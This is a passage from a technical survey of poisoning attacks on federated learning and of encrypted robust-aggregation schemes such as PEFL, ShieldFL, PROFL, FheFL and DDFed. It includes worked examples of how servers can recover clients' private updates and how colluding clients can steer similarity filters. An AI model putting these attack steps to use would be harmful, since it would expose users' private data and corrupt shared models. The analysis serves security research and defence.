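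Their word-prediction test used posts from 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as one client, and a recurrent network with 10 million parameters. The server picked 100 clients per round. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, reached a mean backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. On average, the server would pick a malicious client only about once in that time. Data poisoning needed far more clients for a similar effect, but the paper gives the number as 400 in the introduction and as 2.5% of clients (about 2,100) in the results.

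Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured untargeted attacks in a system where every client takes part in every round. They trained LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST's handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With plain averaging, mean accuracy across eight model-poisoning attacks was 62.4% on MNIST and 57.2% on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, mean accuracy across all the aggregation rules was 95.1% and 71.2%, respectively. The attacks did more damage when data differed between clients. When clients sent a gradient after each step, accuracy on MNIST with plain averaging was 71.2% if their data were similar and 47.0% if they were not.

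The benchmark also covered seven attacks that use altered data, most of them backdoors and some with scaled updates. On MNIST, the model trained with plain averaging gave the attacker's chosen answer on 76.7% of the poisoned test inputs but had an overall accuracy of 89.6%, so checking only overall accuracy would have underestimated the problem.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most research on untargeted attacks assumes impossible numbers of malicious clients. Earlier studies typically tested attacks in which 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at around $25 each, rent a botnet or compromise a popular app, and then keep the malicious code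 working as the training software changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more easily from stolen passwords or bank fraud.

Drawing on surveys and discussions among practitioners, they consider up to 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. They tested these shares on a plain average:

| Data | Clients | Accuracy without attack | With 0.1% data poisoning | With 0.01% model poisoning |
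|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and only about 2 from model poisoning. FEMNIST is the most informative of the three tests because 0.01% of its clients is three or four, while in the other two tests it is less than one.

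The argument that data poisoning poses little threat is convincing for untargeted attacks. In the attacks that produced the losses in the table, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while honest clients in the FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 tests had about 20 to 50 each. With more realistic amounts of false data, Shejwalkar and colleagues found negligible damage even when 10% of clients were malicious. They suggest limiting how much data each client may use. The app itself could enforce this without revealing anything to the server, because a data poisoner hasn't tampered with the software.

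The results for model poisoning are less reassuring. Shejwalkar and colleagues say the plain average is resilient because the server selects clients at random and in many rounds picks no malicious ones. They also found that a single malicious client, once picked, prevents any further learning. In the FEMNIST test, the server selected 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, making 25,000 selections in all. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 2.5 of those selections would be of malicious clients, so the attacker would probably get at least one chance to wreck the model.

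The accuracy figures partly hide this because they record the best accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that trained well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still score well. This measure is fair for an operator who keeps earlier copies and notices the collapse, but it reveals little about the final model.

Larger rounds weaken the protection from random selection. Shejwalkar and colleagues selected 25 to 50 clients per round but note that production systems may select up to 5,000. At that size, if 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 39% of rounds would include at least one of them. For Gboard, 0.01% of clients would be 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at $25 each.

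Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm clipping was enough to counter untargeted attacks at realistic shares of malicious clients, with almost no overhead, and they don't recommend leaving the average unprotected. Their optimism about production systems therefore depends on clipping, which encryption makes much harder.

The study also leaves out backdoors, which need far fewer malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy with 0.01% of clients malicious, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

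Other researchers have looked for cheaper ways to control a large share of clients. The MPAF and PoisonedFL attacks use fake clients that run on emulators or virtual machines instead of hacked phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can keep fake clients out, and say that an operator who can't should fix that before deploying federated learning. Mouri and colleagues agree that client verification may expose fake clients. They propose malware that works independently on each device, which avoids the cost and visibility of a central command server. This makes a large attack easier to coordinate, but the malware still has to reach the devices. Mouri and colleagues put the share needed for a successful attack at around 20%, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million.

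The 2026 study by Chen and colleagues largely supports the sceptics and extends the question to backdoors. They re-implemented attacks on image, text and tabular tasks, selected clients at random, and varied the clients' data, computing power and connections. Attacks that had looked consistently strong in idealised tests became unstable and depended more on the dataset. Several lost their effect or visibly damaged the main task, which makes a backdoor easier to notice.

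Chen and colleagues also calculate how much difference random client selection makes. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability must control 71 of the 100. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times running. If the attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, the chance that all five rounds include at least one of them is about 13%.

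Consortiums of banks or hospitals differ because they have at most about a hundred members, all of whom take part in every round. One malicious member in a consortium of ten makes up 10% of the participants, and random selection offers no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning unlikely here because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would risk criminal liability. Mouri and colleagues agree that coordinated attacks on several such institutions are unrealistic. Neither argument rules out a single dishonest or hacked member.

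Existing software offers little protection if the sceptics are wrong. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, 11 of which have no defence against poisoning. Seven of the nine industrial ones support secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation (joint calculation on hidden values), all of which can hide updates, and five of those seven have no defence against poisoning. Chen and colleagues nevertheless cite the lack of secure aggregation in more than half of the nine as evidence against attacks that rely on hidden updates.

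All the damage figures above come from simulations, partly because data from real deployments are proprietary, as Shejwalkar and colleagues note. Mouri and colleagues illustrate their threat with a hypothetical attack on Gboard. The real malware they cite as precedents, including Triada and Stuxnet, shows that attackers can tamper with devices unnoticed, but it didn't target federated learning.

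## Can two servers compare encrypted updates without learning them?

To filter encrypted updates, a server must first score them, which means multiplying or comparing encrypted numbers. Many designs split this work between two non-colluding servers. The first server collects the encrypted updates, masks them with random numbers and sends them to the second. The second server decrypts the masked updates, does the arithmetic and returns the result. The first server then removes the effect of the random numbers. The first server can't decrypt an update by itself, and the second sees only masked updates.

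Two servers can, in principle, compute similarity scores on encrypted updates without learning the updates, but several published protocols masked the values incorrectly. PEFL, ShieldFL and LSFL, published between 2021 and 2023, all leak private information even to a server that follows the protocol. A 2025 repair of ShieldFL stops that leak, but the first server can still read every update if a single client helps it.

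### PEFL reuses its random numbers

In PEFL, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, a service provider collects the encrypted updates and a rented cloud platform holds the secret key. The filter computes the Pearson correlation between each client's update and the coordinate-wise median of all updates. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two vectors after subtracting from each the mean of its own entries. The correlation determines how much the update counts in the final sum.

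Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024) worked out what the platform sees at each step in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*. To find the median, the provider adds the same random number to every client's value for a given parameter. Take the five clients from the earlier example, with values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −20, and a random number of 7. The platform decrypts 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.0 and −13, picks the median, 8.0, and returns it in encrypted form. The provider subtracts 7 and has an encryption of 1.0. The result is correct, but the platform learns the exact differences between the clients' values for every parameter.

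The remaining steps reveal the updates themselves to the platform. The provider multiplies all entries of a client's update by one random number for the correlation, and adds another random number to all of them for the final sum. Suppose the update is (0.3, 0.5), the multiplier is 4 and the added number is 10. The platform sees (1.2, 2.0) and later (10.3, 10.5). The two entries differ by 0.8 in the first vector and by 0.2 in the second, so the multiplier must be 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and dividing the first vector by 4 gives (0.3, 0.5). The platform can do this for every client without outside help or breaking the protocol.

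Schneider and colleagues describe a second attack, in which the platform registers as a client. It knows its own update, so it can subtract it from the disguised version in the median step, find the random number for each parameter and read everyone else's values. They argue that a platform doing this still follows the protocol. The platform doesn't have to be a client, though, which answers a possible objection from Liu and colleagues that they assumed the platform and the clients to be separate parties. It needs to know only one entry of one update, however it finds out. That entry reveals the random number for its parameter, and so every client's value for that parameter. Each value reveals that client's multiplier, and with it the client's whole update.

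Adding a different random number to each client's value would stop the leak in the median step but make the median wrong. If the provider adds 7 to a value of 1.0 and 3 to a value of 1.1, the platform gets 8.0 and 4.1 and puts them in the wrong order. PEFL's correlation step has a similar constraint, because the correlation stays the same only if all entries of an update have the same multiplier.

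Schneider and colleagues first published their attack in January 2023. By September 2024, PEFL had 206 citations, and Schneider and colleagues listed four later papers that had repeated its errors or reused its protocols. They attributed this to the low visibility of their first comment and released it again as a preprint.

### ShieldFL splits the key

In PEFL, the platform has the whole key, so it can read any ciphertext that reaches it. ShieldFL, a scheme by Ma and colleagues, splits a Paillier key between two servers so that neither can decrypt alone.

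In the earlier Paillier example, the ciphertext 146 hid the number 7, and the public modulus was 35. Anyone who knows the secret primes can calculate a secret exponent, which is 36 here. Dividing 146³⁶ by 35², or 1,225, leaves a remainder of 246, which is 1 + 35 × 7 and so gives the 7. Suppose Server 1 holds the exponent 17 and Server 2 holds 19, which add up to 36. Server 1 divides 146¹⁷ by 1,225 and gets a remainder of 391, and Server 2 does the same with 146¹⁹ and gets 881. Each remainder is a partial decryption. Multiplying the two and dividing by 1,225 again leaves 246. In real systems the shares are enormous random numbers, and one share reveals nothing useful about the key.

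*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol step by step before attacking it. Each client scales its update to length 1, encrypts it and sends it to Server 1. Server 1 checks that the length is 1, which prevents a malicious client from gaining influence with a huge update. The fixed length also makes directions simpler to compare, because the cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is their inner product.

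The servers then compare each update with the global update from the previous round, which is also encrypted:

1. Server 1 adds a random mask to both encrypted vectors, partially decrypts them and sends them to Server 2.
2. Server 2 completes the decryption, calculates the inner product of the two masked vectors and returns it in encrypted form.
3. Server 1 removes the mask's effect from the encrypted product and sends the corrected ciphertext to Server 2.
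4. Server 2 partially decrypts it, and Server 1 completes the decryption and reads the similarity.

Suppose a client's update is (0.6, 0.8) and the last global update is (1, 0), so the correct similarity is 0.6. (Paillier encryption needs whole numbers, so a real system would scale these values up and round them.) With the mask (5, −2), Server 2 gets (5.6, −1.2) and (6, −2) and calculates 33.6 + 2.4 = 36. The excess of 35.4 is the sum of the mask's inner products with the client's update (1.4), the global update (5) and itself (29). Server 1 has the mask and encrypted copies of both vectors. Paillier ciphertexts allow addition and multiplication by known numbers, so Server 1 can subtract all three products without decrypting anything.

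Server 1 compares each client's update with the last global update and takes the least similar one as a "poisonous" baseline. It then compares every update with this baseline in the same way. A client's confidence is 1 minus its update's similarity to the baseline, and its weight is its share of the total confidence.

Suppose the last global update was (1, 0). A malicious client reverses it and sends (−1, 0), while two honest clients send (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their similarities to the last global update are −1, 0.6 and 0.8, so the malicious update is the least similar and becomes the baseline. The honest updates have similarities of −0.6 and −0.8 to the baseline, which give them confidences of 1.6 and 1.8. The baseline has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its confidence is 0. The honest clients therefore get weights of 47% and 53%, and the new global update is about (0.71, 0.69).

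The formula always gives the baseline client a weight of zero, even in a round without an attack. An honest client with unusual data could therefore lose its whole contribution, which would matter if there were only a few clients.

Two colluding clients can also choose the baseline. Suppose one sends (−0.8, 0.6) as a decoy and the other sends its opposite, (0.8, −0.6), while the two honest clients send the same updates as before. The decoy is the least similar to the last global update, so it becomes the baseline. The other malicious update is as far from the decoy as possible, so it gets the highest confidence, 2, while the honest clients get 1 and 1.28. The global update becomes about (0.75, 0.09), compared with the honest clients' average of (0.7, 0.7). Plain averaging of all four updates would have given (0.35, 0.35), which is half as long as the honest average but points in the same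 direction.

### What Server 2 can work out

Server 1 adds the same random mask to both vectors, so the mask cancels when Server 2 subtracts one from the other. In the example, Server 2 gets (5.6, −1.2) and (6, −2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.4, 0.8), the exact difference between the client's update and the last global update. Anyone who knows that the global update was (1, 0) can add this difference to it and recover the client's update, (0.6, 0.8).

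Every client knows the global update, because clients need it to update their models. Server 2 would have to get it from one client, register as a client itself, or calculate it from the model if the operator published the model after each round. Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that a single compromised client could reconstruct the others' updates, but a client never sees the masked vectors, so it would need Server 2's cooperation.

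Server 2 can learn the difference between any two clients' updates without help. It takes each client's difference from the global update and subtracts one from the other, which cancels the global update. If Server 2 learns one client's update, it can therefore calculate all the others.

In small models, Server 2 may be able to recover the updates without already knowing any vector. Each update has length 1 and equals the unknown global update plus a difference that Server 2 knows, so each client gives one equation. With more clients than parameters, these equations generally have only one solution. Models with millions of parameters have far too few clients for this, but the differences are still exposed.

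### Does the mask have to be the same?

Wu and colleagues considered using a separate mask for each vector but rejected it. They write that a shared mask is "inevitable to maintain the correctness" of the calculation, because masking preserves the cosine similarity between two vectors only if both masks are equal.

The example contradicts this, because a shared mask doesn't preserve cosine similarity either. The original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but with the same mask they become (5.6, −1.2) and (6, −2), whose similarity is 0.99. ShieldFL gets the right answer because Server 1 removes the mask's effect afterwards, which it can do just as well with two masks.

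The following calculation is not from their paper. Server 1 keeps the mask (5, −2) for the client's update but uses (3, 1) for the global update. Server 2 now sees (5.6, −1.2) and (4, 1), whose inner product is 22.4 − 1.2 = 21.2. The excess again has three parts:

- the client's update times the second mask: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6
- the global update times the first mask: 1 × 5 + 0 × (−2) = 5
- the two masks multiplied together: 5 × 3 + (−2) × 1 = 13

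Server 1 calculates the third part directly. It can calculate the other two under encryption because each multiplies a hidden vector by numbers that Server 1 knows. Subtracting all three parts from 21.2 gives 21.2 − 2.6 − 5 − 13 = 0.6, the correct similarity. Server 2 can still subtract one vector from the other, but it learns nothing from the result, (1.6, −2.2), because that result contains the difference between two independent random masks.

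The second mask adds little work. With a shared mask, Server 1 can add the two encrypted vectors and multiply the sum by the mask, which takes one multiplication by a known number per parameter. Separate masks take two such multiplications per parameter, but Server 1 can then mask the global update once per round and reuse it for all comparisons, as long as each client's update has its own fresh mask.

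This works because an inner product is a sum of products, so the masks' contributions can be separated from the result. The median in PEFL instead depends on the order of the values, and no comparable correction restores that order once different masks have scrambled it.

### PROFL uses two masks but leaks elsewhere

Two separate masks had in fact appeared in print two years before Wu and colleagues called a shared one inevitable. Zhong and Wang (2023), in *PROFL*, use the same kind of split Paillier key as ShieldFL but compare updates by distance instead of direction. Their filter is based on Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one. It keeps half of the updates, removes extreme values for each parameter and takes the median of the rest. Zhong and Wang report 39% to 75% better accuracy under attack than similar private schemes achieve. (Their text says to keep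 the updates with the largest total distance from the others, but the filter needs the smallest.)

To find the distance between two updates, Server 1 gives each update its own mask. Server 2 decrypts the masked updates, subtracts one from the other and squares the difference for each parameter. Server 1 then removes the masks' effect under encryption, as in the calculation above. Server 2 learns nothing from this step.

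However, Server 1 learns far too much, because Server 2 returns the squares unencrypted. Suppose two clients have values of 9 and 4 for some parameter, and Server 1 picks the masks 100 and 30. Server 2 sees 109 and 34 and returns the square of their difference, 75² = 5,625. Server 1 takes the square root and gets 75 or −75. Its masks differ by 70, so the clients' values must differ by either 5 or −145. With masks of realistic size, the wrong answer is implausibly large, so Server 1 can easily rule it out. If Server 2 returned only the remainder after dividing by the Paillier modulus, Server 1 couldn't take an ordinary square root, but it could still test every plausible difference.

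Server 1 can therefore calculate the difference between any two clients' values for every parameter. It also receives the final median unencrypted, because it updates the global model. If three clients remain after filtering and Server 1 knows that their values differ by 3 and 2, a median of 6 means that the values are 9, 6 and 4. Server 1 can then use the differences to calculate the values of the clients that the filter rejected. Under the protocol as published, it can recover every update without anyone's help. Server 2 could prevent this by encrypting the squares before returning them, as it does with the inner product in ShieldFL.

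The median step has another weakness. Server 1 adds the same mask to all the remaining clients' values for a parameter, as the provider does in PEFL, so Server 2 sees the exact differences between those values. If a client that knows the new global model tells Server 2 the true median, Server 2 can calculate the mask and the values.

### LSFL leaks without encryption

*LSFL* (2023) was designed for small devices that have little computing power and often lose their connection, so it avoids computationally heavy encryption. Clients split their updates into additive shares for two servers, which compare each update with the median of all updates. *On the Security of "LSFL"* (Wu, Zhang and Luo, 2024) is a two-page response in the same journal. According to the 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, LSFL leaks private data while the two servers aggregate the updates.

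Wu and colleagues see a common cause for the weaknesses in ShieldFL and LSFL. Both schemes compare many updates with the same baseline, which makes it easy to reuse a random number where a fresh one is needed. Splitting values into shares doesn't protect a badly masked number if the servers later combine its shares.

### The repair multiplies before it masks

Wu and colleagues replaced Paillier encryption with CKKS, which can multiply two encrypted numbers, so Server 1 no longer needs Server 2 for the multiplication. Server 1 multiplies the encrypted update and the encrypted global update entry by entry, adds random masks to the products and partially decrypts them. Server 2 completes the decryption, adds up the masked products and returns the total. Server 1 then subtracts the sum of its masks.

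With the same vectors as before, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0 = 0. Server 1 adds the mask (5, −2), so Server 2 sees 5.6 and −2 and returns their sum, 3.6. Server 1 then subtracts the sum of the mask, 5 − 2 = 3, and gets 0.6. Server 2 sees only two numbers, each with its own random mask, and has no second vector with the same mask that it could subtract to cancel the mask. For the length check, Server 1 multiplies the update by itself in the same way and tests whether the total is 1, within a small tolerance because CKKS results are approximate.

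The description contains an error that an implementation would have to correct. To save space, Wu and colleagues pack two neighbouring entries into one complex number, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes 0.6 + 0.8i and (1, 0) becomes 1 + 0i. CKKS then multiplies these as complex numbers, giving 0.6 + 0.8i, whose parts add up to 1.4 instead of 0.6. The length check also fails. The square of 0.6 + 0.8i is −0.28 + 0.96i, whose parts add up to 0.68 instead of 1, so Server 1 would reject an honest update. Packing one entry into each complex number fixes this but doubles the number of ciphertexts. Alternatively, Server 1 could reverse the sign of one vector's imaginary parts before multiplying and use only the real part of the result.

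Even with twice as many ciphertexts, the repair needs much less bandwidth than ShieldFL. Wu and colleagues give the size of a Paillier ciphertext as at least 6,144 bits, and each holds one entry. A CKKS ciphertext with their settings has 4,096 coefficients of 56 bits and holds 1,024 entries if each complex number holds only one entry. The table applies these sizes and Wu and colleagues' traffic formulas to an update with one million parameters.

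| | ShieldFL | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one encrypted update | 768 MB | 28 MB |
| Traffic for filtering, per client and round | 7.7 GB | 56 MB |
| Messages between the servers per similarity score | 4 | 2 |

An unencrypted update of this size would take 4 MB with 32-bit numbers. For 32 clients, ShieldFL's filter would have to move about 246 GB between the servers in every round, which makes it unusable for most modern models. *AegisFL* rates the efficiency of both PEFL and ShieldFL as low in a comparison table. Wu and colleagues also calculate that the repair takes less computation, even though Server 1 now has to multiply ciphertexts.

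### Credit scores and outlier removal

Wu and colleagues also changed how Server 1 turns similarities into weights, making a client's confidence proportional to e⁻ˢ, where s is its similarity to the baseline. In the earlier example with one reversed update, the honest clients get confidences of about 41% and 50%, and the malicious client gets 8% instead of 0%. The change lets honest clients with unusual data keep some influence, but it does the same for attackers.

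A credit score reduces this influence over time. After each round, Server 1 calculates

new credit = α · (old credit) + (1 − α) · confidence

with α between 0.7 and 0.95, and weights each client by its credit times its confidence. If the malicious client kept sending the reversed update and the similarities stayed the same, its credit would fall towards 0.08 and its weight to less than 2%. Server 1 also excludes clients whose weight is below a threshold, for which Wu and colleagues suggest 0.05. This value suits only small groups. With 100 clients the average weight is 0.01, so the rule would exclude almost everyone.

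Another rule removes clients whose weight is unusually high. An attacker who can estimate the honest average may send that average plus a small harmful deviation, and so look more trustworthy than the honest clients. Server 1 sorts the upper half of the weights, looks for a gap of more than 1/(2n) between neighbours, where n is the number of clients, and discards every client above any such gap. In the decoy example, the favoured malicious client would get about half of the total weight and the next client about a quarter. That gap of about 0.25 exceeds the four-client limit of 0.125, so Server 1 would discard the malicious update. It would also discard an honest client that happened to be unusually far from the baseline.

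Server 1 then raises the credit of the clients it has discarded in this way, so that they stand out again in the next round. This could backfire if several malicious clients send similar updates next time, because there may be no gap between their weights, and the client that Server 1 caught before would now have extra credit.

### Which parties must not cooperate?

All these schemes fail if the two servers cooperate, because together they have the whole key or all the shares. Clients couldn't detect this, since the servers would only need to exchange a few numbers privately. *Dual Defense* calls it impractical to assume that the servers won't cooperate, and adds that a second server disrupts the usual structure of federated learning. In PEFL, the second server is a cloud service that charges for use, so it does business with the provider it is supposed to prevent from seeing the data.

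ShieldFL, PROFL and the repair also need a key centre, which creates the secret key and splits it. Anyone who controls the key centre can read every update they intercept. Deleting the key after set-up would reduce this risk, but in ShieldFL and the repair each client needs its own share, so the key centre would have to keep the key if new clients were to join later.

The clients' shares create a more serious problem. The key centre splits the same key once for the two servers and again for each client, giving one part to the client and the other to Server 1. In the small Paillier example, the key was 36 and the servers had 17 and 19. For one client, the key centre might split 36 into 30 for Server 1 and 6 for the client. For another, it might give 11 to Server 1 and 25 to the client.

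Clients need these shares to read the global update. At the end of a round, Server 1 partially decrypts the new global update with the share 30, and the first client completes the decryption with its share, 6. Server 2 takes no part. But all clients encrypt their updates with the same public key, so these two shares can also decrypt any client's update. Server 1 already stores all of those updates, so it needs only one cooperating client to read them, and its operator could register a phone as that client. In the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, by contrast, a server needs the cooperation of at least t clients.

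Wu and colleagues state in their introduction that each ShieldFL client encrypts under a unique key, which would prevent this. But their description of the protocol has only one public key, and their repair distributes the shares in the same way. They allow for malicious clients and one corrupted server, and claim that updates remain private as long as the two servers don't collude. That claim is false if Server 1 is corrupted and cooperates with a malicious client.

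Server 2 gains less from a client's key share. In the example, its share of 19 and the first client's share of 6 add up to 25, which decrypts nothing. In ShieldFL, Server 2 doesn't need the key, because a client can tell it the global update and it can work out the rest from the differences that the repeated masks expose. The repair doesn't give Server 2 those differences.

Zhong and Wang gave PROFL two separate keys to guard against collusion between clients and servers. The key for the updates is split only between the servers, and clients have a different key that decrypts only the global model. Server 1 and a client therefore can't combine their keys to read an update, although the unencrypted squares mean Server 1 doesn't need to. The drawback of this separation is that Server 1 sees the global model, which ShieldFL keeps from both servers.

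A different final step would avoid that choice. Server 1 could add a random mask to the encrypted global update, and the two servers could jointly decrypt the masked version for Server 2. Server 2 would send it to the clients over a private connection, and Server 1 would send them the mask. The clients could then subtract the mask and read the global update without a share of the key, and neither server would see the unmasked update.

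A server that breaks the protocol is harder to guard against. In 2025, Wu and colleagues claimed that a malicious server could falsify the repair's results but not read updates. However, their confidentiality proof covers only servers that follow the protocol. In the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) claim security even with one malicious server.

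A dishonest Server 1 can read individual entries with the same trick that works against FLTrust. It multiplies the client's update (0.6, 0.8) by (0, 1) instead of by the last global update. The products are 0 and 0.8, and with the mask (5, −2) added, Server 2 sees 5 and −1.2. Server 2 returns their sum, 3.8, and Server 1 subtracts the mask's sum, 3, to get 0.8, the client's second entry. Server 2 can't detect the substitution because the masked products look random whichever vector Server 1 used. Each exchange reveals only one number, so copying a large update would take a conspicuous number of requests, but even a single entry can be revealing.

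In ShieldFL, Server 1 can do this even more directly. In the last step of each comparison, Server 2 helps decrypt whatever ciphertext Server 1 presents as a similarity score, and Server 1 could present an encrypted entry instead. Wu and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs or authentication codes to verify the servers' calculations, but leave both to future work.

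## Can a single server filter updates under homomorphic or functional encryption?

A single server can compute similarity scores on encrypted updates, but it must not hold the key that decrypts the scores, because in ordinary homomorphic encryption the same key would also decrypt the updates. Four designs address this differently. *FheFL* (Rahulamathavan, Herath and colleagues, 2023) lets the server decrypt only totals over all clients. DDFed, the scheme in *Dual Defense*, gives the key to the clients. *Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) leaves decryption to a trusted key centre. *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) uses functional encryption, where a key reveals only one chosen function of the encrypted data.

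FheFL, DDFed, SRFed and Lancelot all avoid splitting the work between two ordinary servers, but Lancelot's key centre is effectively a second server. In the other three, malicious clients can get past the filter without breaking any encryption.

### Why CKKS makes comparisons expensive

CKKS can only add and multiply, and it limits the number of successive multiplications. In the earlier example, CKKS stored 1.25 as about 1,250. The product of two such numbers is a thousand times too large, so the server has to scale it down. Each rescaling uses up part of the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps round. A calculation's multiplicative depth is the number of successive multiplications it needs.

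A larger modulus allows more depth or more precision but needs longer ciphertexts to stay secure. FheFL needs a depth of 4. With a 218-bit modulus, this leaves 25 bits of precision, and encryption lowered the model's accuracy by 6.5% with 100 clients. A 438-bit modulus leaves 60 bits of precision and reduced the accuracy loss to 2.7%, but the server took almost twice as long.

To compare two hidden numbers, the server has to find out whether their difference is positive. No polynomial gives that answer exactly, so the server has to approximate it. One standard choice is

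f(x) = (3x − x³) / 2

which pushes numbers between 0 and 1 towards 1, and numbers between −1 and 0 towards −1. Starting from 0.1, applying f again and again gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. Each application has a depth of 2, so these eight steps need a depth of 16. A difference of 0.01 needs about six more steps.

The standard method for sorting 32 values uses 191 comparisons in 15 stages, and each stage needs the results of the one before. Each stage has a depth of 16 for the comparisons and 1 for swapping the values, so the total depth is 255. The server could instead compare all 496 pairs in one stage, but this takes more comparisons, and the server would still have to turn the results into a selection. It could also refresh a ciphertext that has no depth left, but this is slow. Single-server designs therefore either use a rule without comparisons or send the scores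 to someone who can decrypt them.

### FheFL decrypts only totals

FheFL replaces selection with weights. The server computes the squared length dᵤ of each client's gradient and gives client u the weight

pᵤ = (1 − dᵤ / D) / (U − 1)

where D is the total of all the squared lengths and U is the number of clients. Longer updates count for less, and the weights add up to 1. Once the server knows D, it can calculate the weights under encryption without comparing anything.

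Each client encrypts with its own key. In a simplified version without noise, a client with key s encrypts the value x as a · s + x, where a is a public number that all clients share. If a is 3, client 1, with key 2 and value 4, sends 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, and client 2, with key 5 and value 1, sends 3 × 5 + 1 = 16. The server adds these to get 26. To let the server decrypt this sum, the clients also send their keys under a mask that cancels when the keys are added, as in secure aggregation. With the mask 50, client 1 sends 2 + 50 = 52 and client 2 sends 5 − 50 = −45. The server adds these to get 7, the sum of the keys, and calculates 26 − 3 × 7 = 5, the sum of the values.

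The server never sees an individual score, and it would need the help of all the other clients to read one client's update. This is much stronger protection than in ShieldFL, where one cooperating client is enough, but it depends on using new masks in every round. Rahulamathavan and colleagues write that clients need to generate their pairwise keys only once, when they join. Suppose that client 1 uses the mask 50 again in the next round, with the new key 7 and the value 6. It sends the ciphertext 27 and the masked key 57. The ciphertext has risen by 17 and the masked key by 5. The change in the key accounts for 3 × 5 = 15 of the 17, so the client's value has risen by exactly 2. If the same clients take part in two rounds, the server can therefore calculate how each client's update changed. Clients could prevent this by deriving a new mask from the pairwise key in every round.

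A more basic problem is that the sum of the keys doesn't decrypt the totals that FheFL needs, because the server has to square encrypted values before adding them. Client 1's value is 10 − 3s, so its square is 100 − 60s + 9s², which gives 16 for s = 2. Client 2's square is 256 − 96s + 9s², which gives 1 for s = 5. To decrypt the sum of the squares, the server needs 60 × 2 + 96 × 5, among other things. Knowing that the keys add up to 7 isn't enough, because 3 and 4 also add up to 7 but would give a different result. CKKS can remove the s² term through a step called relinearisation, but the multipliers of s still differ from client to client.

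The same difficulty arises when the server multiplies each hidden update by its hidden weight. The clients could solve it by multiplying their keys by the right numbers and sending the results under fresh masks, but this would add an exchange of messages for each total, which the published protocol does not include.

Even if the decryption worked, the weights would stop only a lone attacker. In the earlier example, four honest clients sent values around 1 and an attacker sent −20. FheFL would give the attacker a weight of 0.25%, and the result would be 0.95. If a second attacker also sent −20, each attacker would account for almost half of D and get a weight of 10%, and the result would be −3.2. The weights of two identical attackers among six clients never fall below 10%, so they can shift the result by any amount by sending larger updates. The formula also ignores direction, so an attacker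 who sends −1 gets the same weight as an honest client who sends 1.

Rahulamathavan and colleagues restrict their claims to data poisoning by at most 20% of clients, which excludes enormous updates. They consider data poisoning more harmful than model poisoning because it is harder to notice, but in an encrypted system the attacker can choose either.

### DDFed asks the clients to vote

In DDFed, every client has the same secret key and the server has none. A round has five steps:

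1. Each client scales its update to length 1 for scoring, encrypts it and sends it to the server.
2. The server adds noise to the last layer of each update and computes its inner product with the last layer of the previous global model, which is also encrypted.
3. The server sends all the encrypted scores to all the clients.
4. Each client decrypts the scores, selects the clients whose scores are above the mean and returns the list.
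5. The server follows the majority's selection, averages the selected updates under encryption and returns the result for the clients to decrypt.

The clients do the comparisons in plaintext, so the server needs very little multiplicative depth. The vote protects against false lists as long as more than half of the clients are honest. But unless all scores are equal, the rule rejects at least one client in every round, even when nobody attacks.

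A shared key lets clients read any messages they intercept from each other, and a server that obtains the key from one client can read every update. *Dual Defense* treats both the server and the corrupted clients as curious, but its privacy argument doesn't cover collusion between them.

A dishonest server can also use the votes to compare encrypted numbers. It could fill half of the score list with copies of one encrypted entry from a client's update and the other half with encryptions of 0.1. The honest clients would select whichever half was larger, revealing to the server whether the entry exceeds 0.1.

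The noise is meant to stop malicious clients from using the scores to learn about other clients' data. Its strength follows a standard formula from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a result reveals about any one record. The formula has two settings, ε and δ, and smaller values mean more noise. DDFed uses ε = 0.01, so with a typical δ of 1 in 100,000, the noise in each score would have a standard deviation of about 970, while the true scores lie between −1 and 1. No filter could work with such scores, yet DDFed's filter performed well in the experiments.

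The explanation seems to be that the server adds the same noise to every update, since the protocol's notation indexes the noise by round but not by client. All scores then shift equally, which preserves their order but doesn't hide them. Suppose the true scores are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6 and the shift is 500, so the clients see 500.9, 500.8 and 499.4. The first client knows its own update and the previous global model, so it can calculate its true score of 0.9, subtract to find the shift, and recover the other two scores. An attacker can use this feedback to adjust its next update.

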